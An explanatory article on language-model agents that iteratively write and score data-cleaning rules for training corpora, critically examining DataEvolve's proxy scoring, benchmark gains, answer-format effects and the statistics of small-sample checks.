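# Automated data curation by language-model agents in iterative loops, and how it overfits and drifts

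## What a curation loop is and why agents now run it

In machine learning, data curation means deciding which text a model will train on and in what form. In a *curation loop*, most of that work is done by agents, which are language models that can read files, run code and act on the results. The agents examine a sample of the data, write rules for cleaning or selecting it, apply the rules, score the outcome and revise the rules, usually for several rounds and sometimes dozens. Most published loops for training data date from 2026.

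### Training text and what curation can do to it

A language model learns from a corpus, a large collection of text. Software splits the text into tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model starts from random settings and is trained to predict the next token across the whole corpus. Fine-tuning then uses far fewer examples to fit the model to a purpose, such as answering questions or operating software. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report by the ZGCM Team, describes a mid-sized model trained from scratch with about 4.2 trillion tokens for general pretraining, then 4.9 million examples for fine-tuning. Developers compare the resulting models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers.

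Raw web text contains navigation menus, broken equations, near-identical copies and gibberish. A curator can drop, edit or reweight each document.

Dropping documents is the oldest method and takes the least compute. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Darwinism Part I*, built a corpus of scientific books and papers and dropped every document that was smaller than 8 kilobytes or had more than half its characters garbled. Their search for near-duplicates removed another 22% of the documents. A small classifier can judge subtler qualities, such as educational value, but it still keeps or drops each document whole.

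Editing changes a document's wording but keeps the document. In the conservative version, which Qin and colleagues call generative refinement, a language model removes page clutter and repairs split equations or malformed tables, but it must not add outside knowledge. They also have a model spell out reasoning that the original author left implicit, which is closer to writing than to cleaning.

Reweighting changes how often training draws on each text without changing the text itself. The ZGCM Team tested different proportions of web text, code and mathematics on a *proxy model*, a small model trained on candidate data to predict how a large one would perform. Their proxy had 0.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with 7.4 billion in the full model. Some methods keep adjusting the data weights while the main model trains, for example by giving more weight to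 examples the model still does poorly on.

The *rule set* is the set of instructions, or the program, that specifies what to delete, keep, change or select. In a curation loop, the agents try to improve the rule set.

### Why hand-written rules run out

People have mostly written these rules themselves. *Towards Next-Generation LLM Training* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the field still often relies on ad hoc scripts. These work tolerably for one kind of document, but a web corpus contains many kinds. For example, a rule that deletes lines full of stray symbols will clean up a medical page but damage a mathematical one.

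*Data Darwinism Part II* (Mi, Shan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a modern corpus has too many categories for experts to curate by hand. Sorting it by subject, document type and quality gives hundreds or thousands of combinations, each with its own typical faults. For each one, an expert has to read samples, list the problems, draft instructions, test them and redraft. Finding one good worked example for the instructions can mean sifting through dozens of candidates. The paper's own scheme is deliberately coarse, but its five subjects, five document types and two quality levels multiply to 50 categories if every combination occurs. An industrial corpus can be more fragmented. *No Second Run* (2026), a report by SII and Xinxu AI on pretraining a model with the help of agents, counts 1,053 data subsets from six processing pipelines.

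Language models can now do each of the expert's steps at least passably. One model can read the samples and list the faults, another can draft instructions in plain English or code, and a third can carry them out on millions of documents. This is a good reason to try automation, but weaker evidence that automation can handle hundreds of categories, since DataEvolve, the loop Mi and colleagues built, covered eight.

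### The loop and the score that steers it

*No Second Run* reduces self-improving systems to four steps: propose, run, measure, update. In a curation loop, an *observer* finds problems in the data and a *designer* proposes a rule set for them. A *cleaner* runs the rule set on some documents. A *judge*, which may be a language model or a test of a trained model, measures the result. The loop then updates its records and the next round begins. One model may fill several of these roles. The update can be a simple verdict. In the vision-language run in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), the agent marked each version of the data "keep" or "discard" according to its test score.

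The same report names two preconditions for any of this to work. Trials must be cheap enough to repeat many times, and the measurement must line up with the true goal. For pretraining data the two pull against each other, as a little notation from Mi and colleagues makes plain. Let D′ᵢ be the documents of category i after a cleaner has applied rule set sᵢ. Let M(D′) be a model trained on all the cleaned categories together, and let Q be its performance on benchmarks. The true goal is then:

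choose s₁, …, sₘ together to maximise Q(M(D′₁ ∪ … ∪ D′ₘ)).

Evaluating Q once means cleaning the data and training a model from scratch, which Mi and colleagues say takes thousands of GPU-hours per candidate (a GPU-hour is one hour's use of one training chip). Differences between rule sets often appear only after training on hundreds of billions of tokens. If a loop tried 30 rule sets in each of eight categories at 1,000 GPU-hours per trial (the bottom of Mi and colleagues' range), it would use 240,000 GPU-hours. *No Second Run* puts an entire frontier pretraining run at hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours.

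So the designers of such loops settle for a *proxy score*, a cheap measurement that stands in for the real goal. In DataEvolve it is a quality rating S from 1 to 10, averaged over a sample of cleaned documents:

for each category i separately, choose sᵢ to maximise S(D′ᵢ).

The new problem replaces a trained model with a rating. It also chooses each category's rule set separately, whereas the original problem chose all the rule sets jointly. If eight rule sets each remove a little of the same useful material, no single rating will reflect the total loss.

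*No Second Run* argues that a pretrained model's value depends on what later training can make of it, and that no single benchmark score reveals this. On that view, Q is also a proxy, though a better one.

Fine-tuning takes less compute than pretraining. A trial may take around ten GPU-hours, so a loop can train and test a real model every round. This difference in compute explains much of how the published systems differ.

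### Overfitting and drift

A loop that optimizes hard for a proxy score can go wrong in two ways. The first is *overfitting*, in which results improve on the examples or tests that guided the loop but not on others. For example, a designer might work from 50 medical pages, 40 of which happen to come from one journal site that ends every article with a promotional box headed "Key points". A rule that deletes everything after those words cleans all 40 pages and raises the score. But hospitals elsewhere in the corpus put the same heading at the top of their patient leaflets, so the rule deletes the leaflets' contents.

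*Drift* is a change in the data, the rules or the scoring standard that builds up without anyone having chosen it. Suppose each of ten rounds adds a sensible-looking rule against slang, misspelling or chatty asides, and each new rule removes 5% of the informal pages that remain. After ten rounds, about 40% of the original informal pages are gone (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and the corpus has changed *register*, its level of formality, though nobody chose that change. Ordinary filters already do something similar in a single pass. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they can suppress legitimate text in dialects such as African American English.

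Fresh documents would quickly expose the "Key points" rule. They would help little with the second problem if the judge gives formal prose higher scores, because the drifted rules would also score well on fresh documents.

### Published loops

Early work on agents that clean data dealt with tables. In *AutoDCWorkflow*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) gave a language model a dirty table and an analyst's question, and had it choose operations in the data-cleaning program OpenRefine until every relevant column passed the model's own quality report. The researchers checked the results separately on 142 analysis purposes and 96 tables.

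Two later systems also score their curation without training a model. *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) describes a general research agent that, among other tasks, writes cleaning instructions for pretraining text and receives ratings from 1 to 10 on before-and-after pairs. Its curation results are identical to DataEvolve's (672 billion tokens cut to 504 billion, and an average benchmark score of 44.13), and the two papers share several authors, so they almost certainly report the same run and should count as one result. *MetaCurate* (2026) curates trajectories, the step-by-step records of an agent at work. Its loop revises filter rules and grading criteria according to which of two trajectories a language model prefers.

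Meta's *Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent to create data instead of cleaning it. The agent writes exam questions from research papers and tries each one on a weak model and a strong one. The computer-science version keeps a question only if the strong model averages at least 0.65, the weak one scores below 0.5 and the gap is at least 0.2. Each accepted question took 6.6 rounds on average. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these questions did better on separate test questions than one trained on ordinary synthetic questions. However, a single model, Kimi-K2.6, wrote the questions, judged them, supplied the training reward and graded the final test.

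Weco's *AutoData* (2026), spelled with a capital D, is a different system. It searches for methods of selecting existing pretraining documents and scores those methods with small proxy models.

The remaining loops train a model in every round. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) starts from a task description or from a deployed model's labelled mistakes, then assembles data, picks training settings and retrains. For deployed models, it accepts an update only if no more than two previously correct answers turn wrong. In *CURATEEVO* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent rewrites curation code after reading failed trajectories. The score is the retrained model's performance minus a penalty for the amount of training data, and the loop undoes any round that brings no improvement. *MM-DataLoop* (2026) works on data for models that handle images as well as text, and restarts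 training from the same base model each round so that only the data differ.

*Exploring Autonomous Agentic Data Engineering for Model Specialization* (Luo, Ru and colleagues, 2026) most directly tests whether repetition helps. In it, agents wrote programs to generate fine-tuning data for a fixed student model, either in one pass or over as many as 30 rounds with feedback. Without seed questions, all six agents did better with feedback. GPT-5.2's average gain rose from 41% to 57%. These gains are relative, so a rise from 20 correct answers to 30 counts as 50%. Given 1,000 seed questions, five of the six agents still did better with feedback, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain fell from 58% to 49.5%. More rounds therefore don't guarantee a better result, although each figure averages only two runs and the one reversal may be noise.

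| Loop | What the agent sees | What it writes | What scores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDCWorkflow, by Li and colleagues | A dirty table and an analysis purpose | OpenRefine operations | The model's own quality report |
| ASI-Evolve, by Xu and colleagues | Sampled documents, known faults, past scores | Cleaning instructions for each category | A language model's ratings, 1 to 10 |
| *MetaCurate* | Comparisons between pairs of trajectories | Filter rules and grading criteria | A language model's preferences |
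| Autodata, by Kulikov and colleagues | Source documents and reports on rejected questions | Questions with grading criteria | A judge, plus the gap between a weak and a strong model |
| Pioneer Agent, by Atreja and colleagues | A task description or labelled failures | Datasets, settings and training strategy | A trained model on validation data |
| CurateEvo, by Wang and colleagues | Failed trajectories and data statistics | Curation code | A retrained model, minus a data cost |
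| *MM-DataLoop* | Benchmark diagnosis and stored rules | Recipes for the training pool | A retrained model on benchmarks |
| Agentic Data Engineering, by Luo and colleagues | Task description, public test score, wrong answers | Code that generates data | A fine-tuned student model on the public test |

Strictly, *held-out data* are kept out of the loop and used only to check its final result. Atreja and colleagues call their validation set held-out, and Wang and colleagues describe their development set the same way, but both loops use those sets every round. Although the model does not train on them, the search fits to them. By this stricter definition, the held-out data in CurateEvo are its three test benchmarks, which the loop never uses, and in Luo and colleagues' study they are a private test set three times the size of the public one.

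### How much the agents decide

The loops also differ in how much they leave to a person. *ZGCM-1* sets out five levels of autonomy for data cleaning:

| Level | What the person does | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| L1, basic assistance | Defines the rules and inspects the output | Helps with single search patterns or code fixes |
| L2, partial automation | Specifies the pipeline and handles exceptions | Runs the filtering, deduplication and reporting |
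| L3, conditional autonomy | Approves consequential changes | Spots anomalies and proposes or adapts rules |
| L4, high autonomy | Sets the objectives and limits | Sets quality criteria, cleans, selects and mixes, and checks against downstream results |
| L5, full autonomy | Gives no routine direction | Works out what data the model needs and keeps revising the rules |

The ZGCM-1 levels do not translate directly to other scales. *A Survey of Data Agents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also uses numbered levels, but its L4 agent finds its own problems to work on without supervision, while a person still sets the objectives at L4 in ZGCM-1.

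The ZGCM Team's agents receive a list of quality requirements, write and run filtering scripts, inspect the output statistics, and adjust the thresholds until the output meets the requirements. Nine core contributors rated this work on a scale that measures delegation. Five chose L3 and four chose L2, and the team settled on L3. The contributors were rating their own system, and the scale doesn't measure whether the data improved.

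CurateEvo and the loops of Luo and colleagues fit L4 fairly well, because people set the objective and the budget, and the loops choose what to keep based on a trained model's results. ASI-Evolve's curation loop is harder to place. It revises its rules between rounds without human approval, as an L4 system would, but L4 also requires the agent to validate its decisions against downstream outcomes, and within this loop the agent checks them only against another model's rating.

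## DataEvolve step by step: observing, writing, applying and scoring rules

DataEvolve is a good curation loop to examine because Mi and colleagues, who published it in March 2026, documented it unusually well. They gave each of the four roles to a separate model, published the prompts, and then trained models from scratch on the cleaned data to test whether the data had improved. The loop itself doesn't train any models, and rules are kept or dropped based on a judge's ratings of small batches of text.

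### Eight categories of academic web text

The raw data came from Nemotron-CC, a large corpus of web pages that already carry quality labels. Mi and colleagues left out its synthetic part, merged its five quality levels into two ("high" and "not-high"), and used a small classifier to label each page's subject and document type. They kept only "academic" pages in four subjects: mathematics, computer science, medicine and other STEM. Dividing each subject by quality level gave eight categories, which together contain 672 billion tokens.

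The categories differ in size by a factor of almost 40, from 6 billion tokens of not-high mathematics to 233 billion of not-high other STEM. "Other STEM" covers physics, agriculture, construction and military science, and a single rule set has to clean all of it at each quality level. "Academic" is also a loose label, since one of the two sample documents in the paper's appendix is a travel-health warning about bathing in African lakes.

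### One round

All four models come from OpenAI. In each round they do the following:

| Role | Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | GPT-4o-mini | 100 raw documents and the issue list | New entries in the issue list |
| Designer | o4-mini | The issue list, the best earlier rule set and the judge's analysis of it | A revised rule set |
| Cleaner | gpt-oss-120b | 500 raw documents and the rule set | 500 cleaned documents |
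| Judge | gpt-5-mini | 50 pairs of original and cleaned documents, the rule set and the issue list | Ratings from 1 to 10, a written analysis and any new issues |

The *issue list*, which Mi and colleagues call the experience pool, stores the data problems the loop has found so far. The observer must read the list before adding to it, to avoid duplicates, and records each new problem as a separate entry. Typical entries describe broken equations and citations in STEM pages, or code mixed with corrupted symbols in computer science pages. The observer's prompt describes good training text as natural, informative, accurate, clean and safe, but lets the model decide what counts as a problem.

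The designer turns the issue list into a rule set. In DataEvolve, a rule set is a prompt in plain English with a slot for the document's text. The paper prints two in full, as numbered lists of 11 and 12 instructions. In the first round, the designer works only from the issue list. From the second round, it also receives the highest-scoring rule set so far, with the judge's analysis, and revises that rule set. The designer's own prompt describes this as "an evolution, not a revolution" and forbids rules that leave markers such as "removed" in place of deleted text, since a model trained on the data would learn to write them.

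The cleaner applies the rule set to each document separately, so it can delete a sentence that appears twice in one document but cannot detect that a whole document appears twice in the corpus.

The judge then compares 50 of the 500 cleaned documents with their originals. It rates each pair on how completely the cleaning worked, how much the text improved and whether the meaning was preserved. The average rating is the rule set's score. The judge also writes an analysis of which known problems the rule set misses and which instructions the cleaner followed inconsistently. Mi and colleagues don't mention any use for the other 450 cleaned documents.

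Suppose the observer records that many medical pages refer to figures the web crawl did not capture. The designer adds an instruction to delete references to missing figures. The cleaner follows the instruction, but on some pages it deletes the whole sentence containing the reference, including the dose of a drug. If one of those pages is among the 50 the judge scores, the judge can lower its rating and describe the fault, and the designer can narrow the instruction in the next round. Otherwise the fault goes unnoticed and the instruction stays the same.

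### Thirty rounds for each category

After each round, the loop stores the rule set with its score and the judge's analysis in the *rule archive*, which Mi and colleagues call the strategy pool. The next round starts from the highest-scoring entry, a kind of search that computer scientists call hill climbing. For example, if a rule set scores 8.4 and its revision scores 8.1, the designer goes back to the earlier set and tries a different revision.

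The archive holds every attempt, but the designer's prompt includes only the best one. A failed revision can affect later rounds only through new problems that the judge added to the issue list because of it. Without such an entry, nothing prevents the designer from proposing the same change again. The issue list can only grow, because the models have tools to read and add entries but not to correct or delete them. If the observer or the judge records a problem that isn't real, the designer will read about it in every later round.

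The loop draws new documents each round so that a rule set can't be tuned to one fixed batch. As a result, competing rule sets are scored on different documents, and one can score higher partly because its documents were easier to clean.

DataEvolve runs 30 rounds for each category separately and shares no rules between categories. Over all 240 rounds, the cleaner processed 120,000 documents and the judge rated 12,000 pairs. These totals are small compared with the corpus of 672 billion tokens, which makes the loop practical to run. Mi and colleagues fixed the number of rounds in advance. They acknowledge that 30 may be too few and that the loop has no stopping rule.

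At the end, the loop selects the highest-scoring rule set from each archive, whichever round it came from, and the cleaner applies it to the whole category. Because the 30 scores are noisy, picking the highest favours rule sets that scored well partly by luck. The full cleaning run reduced the 672 billion tokens to 504 billion. GAIR, one of the research groups behind the work, released the result publicly as *Darwin-CC*, under a licence that permits reuse with credit. At release, the only documentation on the download page was the name of the licence.

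### The objective and its approximations

In the notation introduced earlier, Mi and colleagues replace Q, the benchmark performance of a trained model, with S, a quality rating for each cleaned category. Their formal account stops there, but the loop makes further approximations that are easier to see when written out. Let sₜ be the rule set from round t, f(d, sₜ) the text that the cleaner returns for document d under that rule set, and r the judge's rating of one pair. The score that enters the archive is:

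Ŝₜ = (1/50) × [ r(d₁, f(d₁, sₜ)) + … + r(d₅₀, f(d₅₀, sₜ)) ]

The loop then picks the round with the largest Ŝₜ.

Ŝₜ is computed on only 50 documents from the category that S covers in full. The loop chooses among the 30 rule sets that the designer wrote, although the formal objective ranges over all possible rule sets. S depends only on the cleaned text, but the judge's rating r also depends on the original because the judge scores how much the text improved as well. A page that was already clean has little room for improvement, so it may get a low rating even if the cleaner rightly leaves it alone. Mi and colleagues acknowledge the broader problem that sample-based ratings are a noisy guide to how a trained model will perform.

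### What high-scoring rule sets have in common

Mi and colleagues compared the high-scoring and low-scoring rule sets in each archive and found four differences. The high-scoring ones use measurable criteria, such as treating passages as duplicates when they are "over 80% identical", while the low-scoring ones use phrases like "clearly truncated" that the cleaner has to interpret. They have the cleaner delete particular elements, such as page tags, personal details and promotional text, and leave the rest of the document in place. They also list what the cleaner must keep, for example theorems and proofs in mathematics or units and drug names in medicine. Finally, they have the cleaner delete a doubtful fragment rather than risk introducing an error by repairing it. Mi and colleagues call this conservative, although it loses text.

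It is plausible that these four traits make a rule set effective, but "effective" here means that the judge rated the rule set's output highly. Mi and colleagues did not train models to test the traits separately. The prompts also called for some of the traits, since the judge had to point out vague instructions and the designer had to consider which content was worth preserving in its subject. If rule sets became more specific over 30 rounds, the prompts are probably part of the reason.

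The same reservation applies to a broader conclusion in the paper, that DataEvolve "learns to clean, not to transform". The final rule sets do remove clutter and tidy formatting, and they don't turn pages into textbook chapters or question-and-answer lists. But the designer's prompt describes its job as writing data-cleaning prompts and includes an instruction to preserve the original meaning, so the loop was unlikely to find anything other than cleaning rules.

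### The training test

To test whether the ratings predicted model performance, Mi and colleagues trained three 3-billion-parameter models from scratch, using the same architecture and training settings and about 500 billion tokens for each. One model trained on the raw text, one on the same text cleaned with a lower-scoring rule set from the archive, and one on Darwin-CC. The researchers then tested all three on 18 benchmarks, including school science, medical exams, reading comprehension and everyday common sense.

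The model trained on raw data averaged 40.17. The average rose to 41.20 with the lower-scoring rule set and to 44.13 with the best rule sets, 3.96 points above raw data. The gap was already 2.49 points halfway through training.

The same number of training tokens can cover different numbers of documents. The training settings (120,000 steps of 1,024 sequences, each 4,096 tokens long) give 503 billion tokens, which is almost exactly one pass through Darwin-CC but only 75% of the raw corpus. If training read each document at most once, the Darwin-CC model saw about a third more of the original pages. This is a legitimate benefit of cleaning, since the same compute covers more material, but the gain then does not come only from better text on each page.

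It also bears on *contamination*, meaning test questions or answers in the training data. Mi and colleagues did not search for test questions in either version. They argue that cleaning is unlikely to change contamination systematically, which is reasonable for the corpus as a whole. But within a fixed training budget, a model trained on a third more pages will also be trained on more of any test questions they contain.

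They also trained models of the same size on three established corpora. DCLM, a broad web corpus filtered with a classifier, gave the highest average score, 42.42. FineWeb-Edu, which selects educational pages, reached 36.52, and the heavily filtered Ultra-FineWeb reached 36.29. The last two averages are hard to interpret because both models scored below 1% on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall on which the raw-data model scored 25%. This looks more like a failure to answer in the expected form than a lack of knowledge.

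Mi and colleagues caution that the comparison "may not be entirely fair" because Darwin-CC contains only academic text on technical subjects, while the other corpora are much broader. They present it as evidence that Darwin-CC is useful, not that it is better in general, and their main evidence is the comparison between cleaned and raw data. The narrow focus should help on science and medical exams and hurt on tests of everyday situations. DCLM led on eight of the 18 benchmarks, including every test of everyday physical and social common sense except CSQA, a question set discussed below.

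### Where the 3.96 points come from

Four of the 18 benchmarks account for most of the average gain. Scores rose by 18.64 points on MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects; by 18.81 on CSQA (CommonsenseQA), which tests everyday concepts; and by 13.48 on MedQA and 12.11 on MedMCQA, which both have medical exam questions. These gains total 63.04 points, which adds 3.50 points to the average across all 18 benchmarks. The other 14 benchmarks together add 0.46.

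In the table below, the averages for the other 14 benchmarks are new calculations from the published scores, with each weighted equally. Chance is the score a model would get by guessing, assuming the usual four-option version of MedQA.

| Benchmark | Chance | Raw data | Lower-scoring rule set | Best rule sets | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25 | 27.49 | 32.55 | 46.13 | 28.54 |
| CSQA | 20 | 20.31 | 20.61 | 39.12 | 20.16 |
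| MedQA | 25 | 26.77 | 26.11 | 40.25 | 24.88 |
| MedMCQA | 25 | 28.86 | 30.28 | 40.97 | 28.15 |
| Average of the other 14 | | 44.26 | 45.15 | 44.85 | 47.28 |
| Average of all 18 | | 40.17 | 41.20 | 44.13 | 42.42 |

The raw-data and DCLM models were both near chance on all four tests. The raw-data model trained on the same kind of academic pages as the Darwin-CC model, so subject matter alone can't explain the jump. Outside these four tests, the best rule sets beat raw data by only 0.59 points on average and trailed DCLM by 2.42. Scores on some benchmarks fell after cleaning, most of all on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene.

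Here, a near-chance score more likely means that a model can't use the answer format than that it doesn't know the answers.

### Knowing an answer and choosing a letter

Developers score multiple-choice tests in two main ways. In the letter format, the prompt contains the question and its options, labelled A, B, C and so on, and the software checks which letter the model assigns the highest probability. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the software compares the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each option.

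The format can matter more than the data. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) scored 22 models with answer letters and in cloze form, without worked examples. The models averaged 69.4% with letters and 39.7% in cloze form on CSQA, but 34.4% and 70.8% on HellaSwag.

Those models had already learned to answer with letters. Models early in pretraining show the reverse pattern on knowledge tests. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) followed a 7-billion-parameter model through training. Its letter-format scores on MMLU stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens, while its cloze scores already showed some knowledge of the answers. The letter scores then overtook the cloze scores. A 3-billion-parameter model that stops at 500 billion tokens could easily be near that threshold.

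Mi and colleagues name their testing software but not the format of each test. The scores suggest that these four required the model to answer with a letter. The raw-data model answered 75% of the school science questions in ARC-Easy correctly but did no better than chance on CSQA's questions about everyday life. Pythia-1B, a much smaller and older model, scored only 63.4% on ARC-Easy in tests by Gu and colleagues, but 50.9% on CSQA in cloze form with five worked examples. The raw-data model is unlikely to have learned less about everyday life than Pythia-1B, so it could probably identify many of the right answers but not match them to letters.

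The gain on these tests still reflects some knowledge. A model that has learned to answer with a letter but knows nothing else scores 25% on MMLU, so the Darwin-CC model's 46% means that it knew a fair number of the answers (about 28%, if it guessed evenly on the rest). But the 18.64-point lead doesn't measure how much more it knew than the raw-data model, which may have known nearly as much.

Mi and colleagues attribute the lead to knowledge, arguing that clutter in raw pages obscures facts and that cleaning lets the model memorise more of them. The two ARC tests give this some support, since the raw-data model already scored far above chance on both. The best rule sets raised scores by 3.65 points on ARC-Easy and 5.80 on the harder ARC-Challenge. The lower-scoring rule set achieved most of these gains, at 2.61 and 4.90 points. Cleaning in general seems to have helped with science questions,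 and the choice of rule set mattered much less there than on MMLU.

If the four big gains do depend on one format, they are not independent. A single newly learned skill could raise all four scores, and it would then count four times in the average of 18 benchmarks.

### One training run per dataset

When a model learns such a skill also depends partly on luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) made 80 copies of a small pretrained model, randomly reset part of the final layers in each, and retrained them all on the same mixture of news text and MMLU practice questions. When practice questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near zero because they couldn't produce valid answers. At 10%, the copies split into two groups, one still near zero and the other at 25% or above, although only the random starting values differed. Above 20%, all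 80 copies could produce valid answers.

This was an artificial set-up with a model of only half a billion parameters. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found something similar in ordinary pretraining runs of even smaller models, reported in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. The same simple skill appeared abruptly, at different points in training depending on the random start, though larger models tended to acquire it earlier.

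Mi and colleagues report one score per dataset, with no repeated runs. They trained six models, including three on established corpora, and only the Darwin-CC model scored far above chance on all four tests. If exactly one of the six had scored that well by luck, there would have been a one-in-six chance that it was the Darwin-CC model, so luck alone is not a far-fetched explanation.

However, the learning curves don't look like a lucky jump near the end. Mi and colleagues report that, on the knowledge tests that gained most, the lead appeared early and widened throughout training. Most likely, cleaned data helped the model learn the letter format sooner and also taught it somewhat more, but the published scores can't show how much each effect contributed. Rescoring the existing models in cloze form would go a long way towards separating the two effects and would require no new training.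 Estimating how much luck contributed would require several runs for each dataset.

### Whether repetition made the difference

Mi and colleagues conclude from the 2.93-point gap between the two cleaned versions that repeated revision is essential and that the judge's ratings reliably reflect how a trained model will perform. The gap shows that the choice of rule set can matter, but it is weaker evidence for either of their conclusions.

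The four tests contribute 3.16 points to the gap, and the other 14 reduce it to 2.93. On those 14, the rule set with the lower judge score did slightly better on average (45.15 against 44.85) and led on 11, although several of the margins are tiny. The rule set with the higher judge score was therefore better mainly on the tests where the answer format is in doubt.

As for repetition, the test compares a high-scoring rule set with a lower-scoring one, but Mi and colleagues don't report which round the lower-scoring set came from or how far apart the scores were. If both came from late rounds, the comparison wouldn't show whether 30 rounds are better than one. Luo and colleagues did compare a single pass with repeated feedback, but for fine-tuning data and with a trained model as the judge. DataEvolve lacks a comparison between the winner of 30 successive revisions and the best of 30 independent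 first drafts, with the same judge scoring both and a model trained on the data from each.

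## What a small sample can and cannot show

The judge rated 12,000 pairs of documents over DataEvolve's 240 rounds. If the average page has 1,000 tokens, the corpus holds about 670 million pages, so the judge rated roughly one page in 56,000. A rule that works well on the pages an agent happened to read may work badly on the rest.

### Missed faults and damaged pages

A small sample can cause two kinds of mistake in a loop. The observer may miss a rare fault, in which case the designer won't write a rule for it and the faulty pages go into training unchanged. This leaves the data no worse than it was before. The more serious mistake is a rule that fixes a common fault but also damages some rare kind of good text, because that damage is hard to find afterwards.

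A fault left in the data can show up in a trained model's output. *No Second Run* describes a pilot model that, given only the word "deepseek", produced what looked like a secret access key and then repeated a block of configuration text until it reached its length limit. Agents wrote a detector for the pattern, ran it over every data subset and traced the fault to poorly cleaned configuration files. They no longer needed a sample because they knew what to look for. Deleted text can't be found this way, so someone would have to compare the cleaned pages with the originals.

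The two rule sets that Mi and colleagues print in full show how such damage could arise. The one for high-quality medical pages tells the cleaner to remove vendor names and replace brand names with a neutral phrase such as "commercial assay", unless the brand is essential to the clinical meaning. This works well on a page full of advertising, but a recall notice for a faulty test kit has to name the brand, and the name would survive only if the cleaner recognised the exception. Another instruction tells the cleaner to soften or delete medical claims and figures that cite no source, which could remove the dose from a patient leaflet. The rule set for lower-quality mathematics pages removes anything whose main purpose is not mathematical reasoning or teaching, so it might delete a mathematician's biography. These examples are hypothetical, and Mi and colleagues don't report how often their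 rules damaged good pages.

Studies of tables give some idea of how hard it is to tell unusual data from wrong data, because researchers can plant the errors and so know the right answers. *Agentic Data Cleaning Without a Clean Reference* (Fadlallah, 2026) compared seven set-ups on financial, clinical and environmental data. The score was F1, which combines the share of flagged values that were wrong with the share of wrong values that were flagged (1 is perfect). An ordinary statistical profile of the data, with no language model, scored 0.561, and the best set-up with a language model scored 0.421. That set-up was also the most cautious of the seven, making no harmful changes but also no direct repairs.

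False alarms matter more when errors are rare. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) tested a model-based check on materials data of the kind researchers extract from scientific papers. The check flagged 4.5% of records even when the data contained no errors. 85% of its flags were correct when 15% of the records were wrong, but only 55% were correct when 5% of the records were wrong. Errors probably also become rarer as a curation loop runs, because the early rules deal with the common faults and later rules target rarer ones. The last rules added may therefore do the most damage for each fault they remove.

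### How rare patterns escape

If a share p of documents contains some pattern, the chance that a random sample of n documents includes no examples of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a pattern in 1 of every 1,000 documents, a sample of 100 has about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of including none. DataEvolve's largest category has 233 billion tokens, so if each document were 1,000 tokens long, such a pattern would affect about 233,000 documents.

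By the same formula, a good result gives only limited reassurance. Suppose the judge finds no damage in 50 pairs. The rule set may still damage some pages. The usual 95% upper bound on the damage rate is the rate at which 50 undamaged pairs in a row would occur only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 5.8%, and the common shortcut of dividing 3 by the sample size gives 6%. In the largest category, 5.8% would be about 14 million pages. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but 50 pairs are too few to show that.

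The following figures are new calculations. They assume random draws and a reader who never overlooks a case.

| Documents checked | Chance of missing a 1-in-100 pattern | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 pattern | Upper bound on damage if none appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 95% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 3.0% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | under 0.01% | 5% | 0.1% |

Readers overlook things. An observer that notices every case has a 5% chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 pattern in 3,000 documents. If it noticed only half the cases, that chance would rise to 22%.

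Even when a damaged page is in the sample and the judge notices it, the score may hardly change. If a ruined page gets a 2 and the others average 9, one ruined page in 50 lowers the average by 0.14. Mi and colleagues don't publish the spread of their ratings, but if the standard deviation were 1.5 points, the average of 50 ratings would vary by about 0.2 from one sample to the next by chance. About a third of the time, a rule set that ruins 2% of pages would then outscore an otherwise equal one that ruins none. The judge's written comment on the ruined page would be much more useful than the score.

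### Sampling by subgroup

Splitting the corpus before sampling helps when a rare pattern is concentrated in one part of it. If every case of the 1-in-1,000 pattern falls in a subgroup that makes up 1% of the corpus, one in ten of that subgroup's pages has the pattern. A sample of 100 pages from the whole corpus would miss it 90% of the time, but 100 pages from the subgroup would miss it only about once in 38,000 tries. If the pattern were spread evenly across the corpus, splitting would make no difference.

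DataEvolve already samples each of its eight categories separately. High-quality mathematics makes up only 7 billion of the 672 billion tokens, so 100 pages drawn from the whole corpus would include none of it about 35% of the time, assuming pages of similar length. With separate sampling, the observer always gets 100 pages from that category.

Within a category, though, pages are drawn at random. "Other STEM", for example, includes military science. If military science made up 1% of the category, 61% of the judge's samples would contain no page about it, so the judge would usually miss a rule that ruined every such page.

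Splitting the data more finely requires more ratings. If the judge rated 50 pairs divided evenly among ten subgroups, each subgroup would get five, and finding all five undamaged would rule out only damage rates above 45%. The judge would see a wider range of text, but its ratings would reveal little about any one kind. To get the 6% bound for every subgroup, it would have to rate 50 pairs from each, or 500 in total. DataEvolve's cleaner already processes 500 documents per round, so most of the extra work would be in judging, provided that those documents were drawn evenly from the ten subgroups.

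Someone also has to think of the right subgroups. This is easier with tables, which come divided into columns. In *TabClean* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026), agents write a reusable cleaning program from a small sample of rows that people have corrected. The sampler adds rows until it reaches a cap or has enough examples of errors, including some from each column known to contain them. If a column still has too few examples, the agents avoid broad changes to it.

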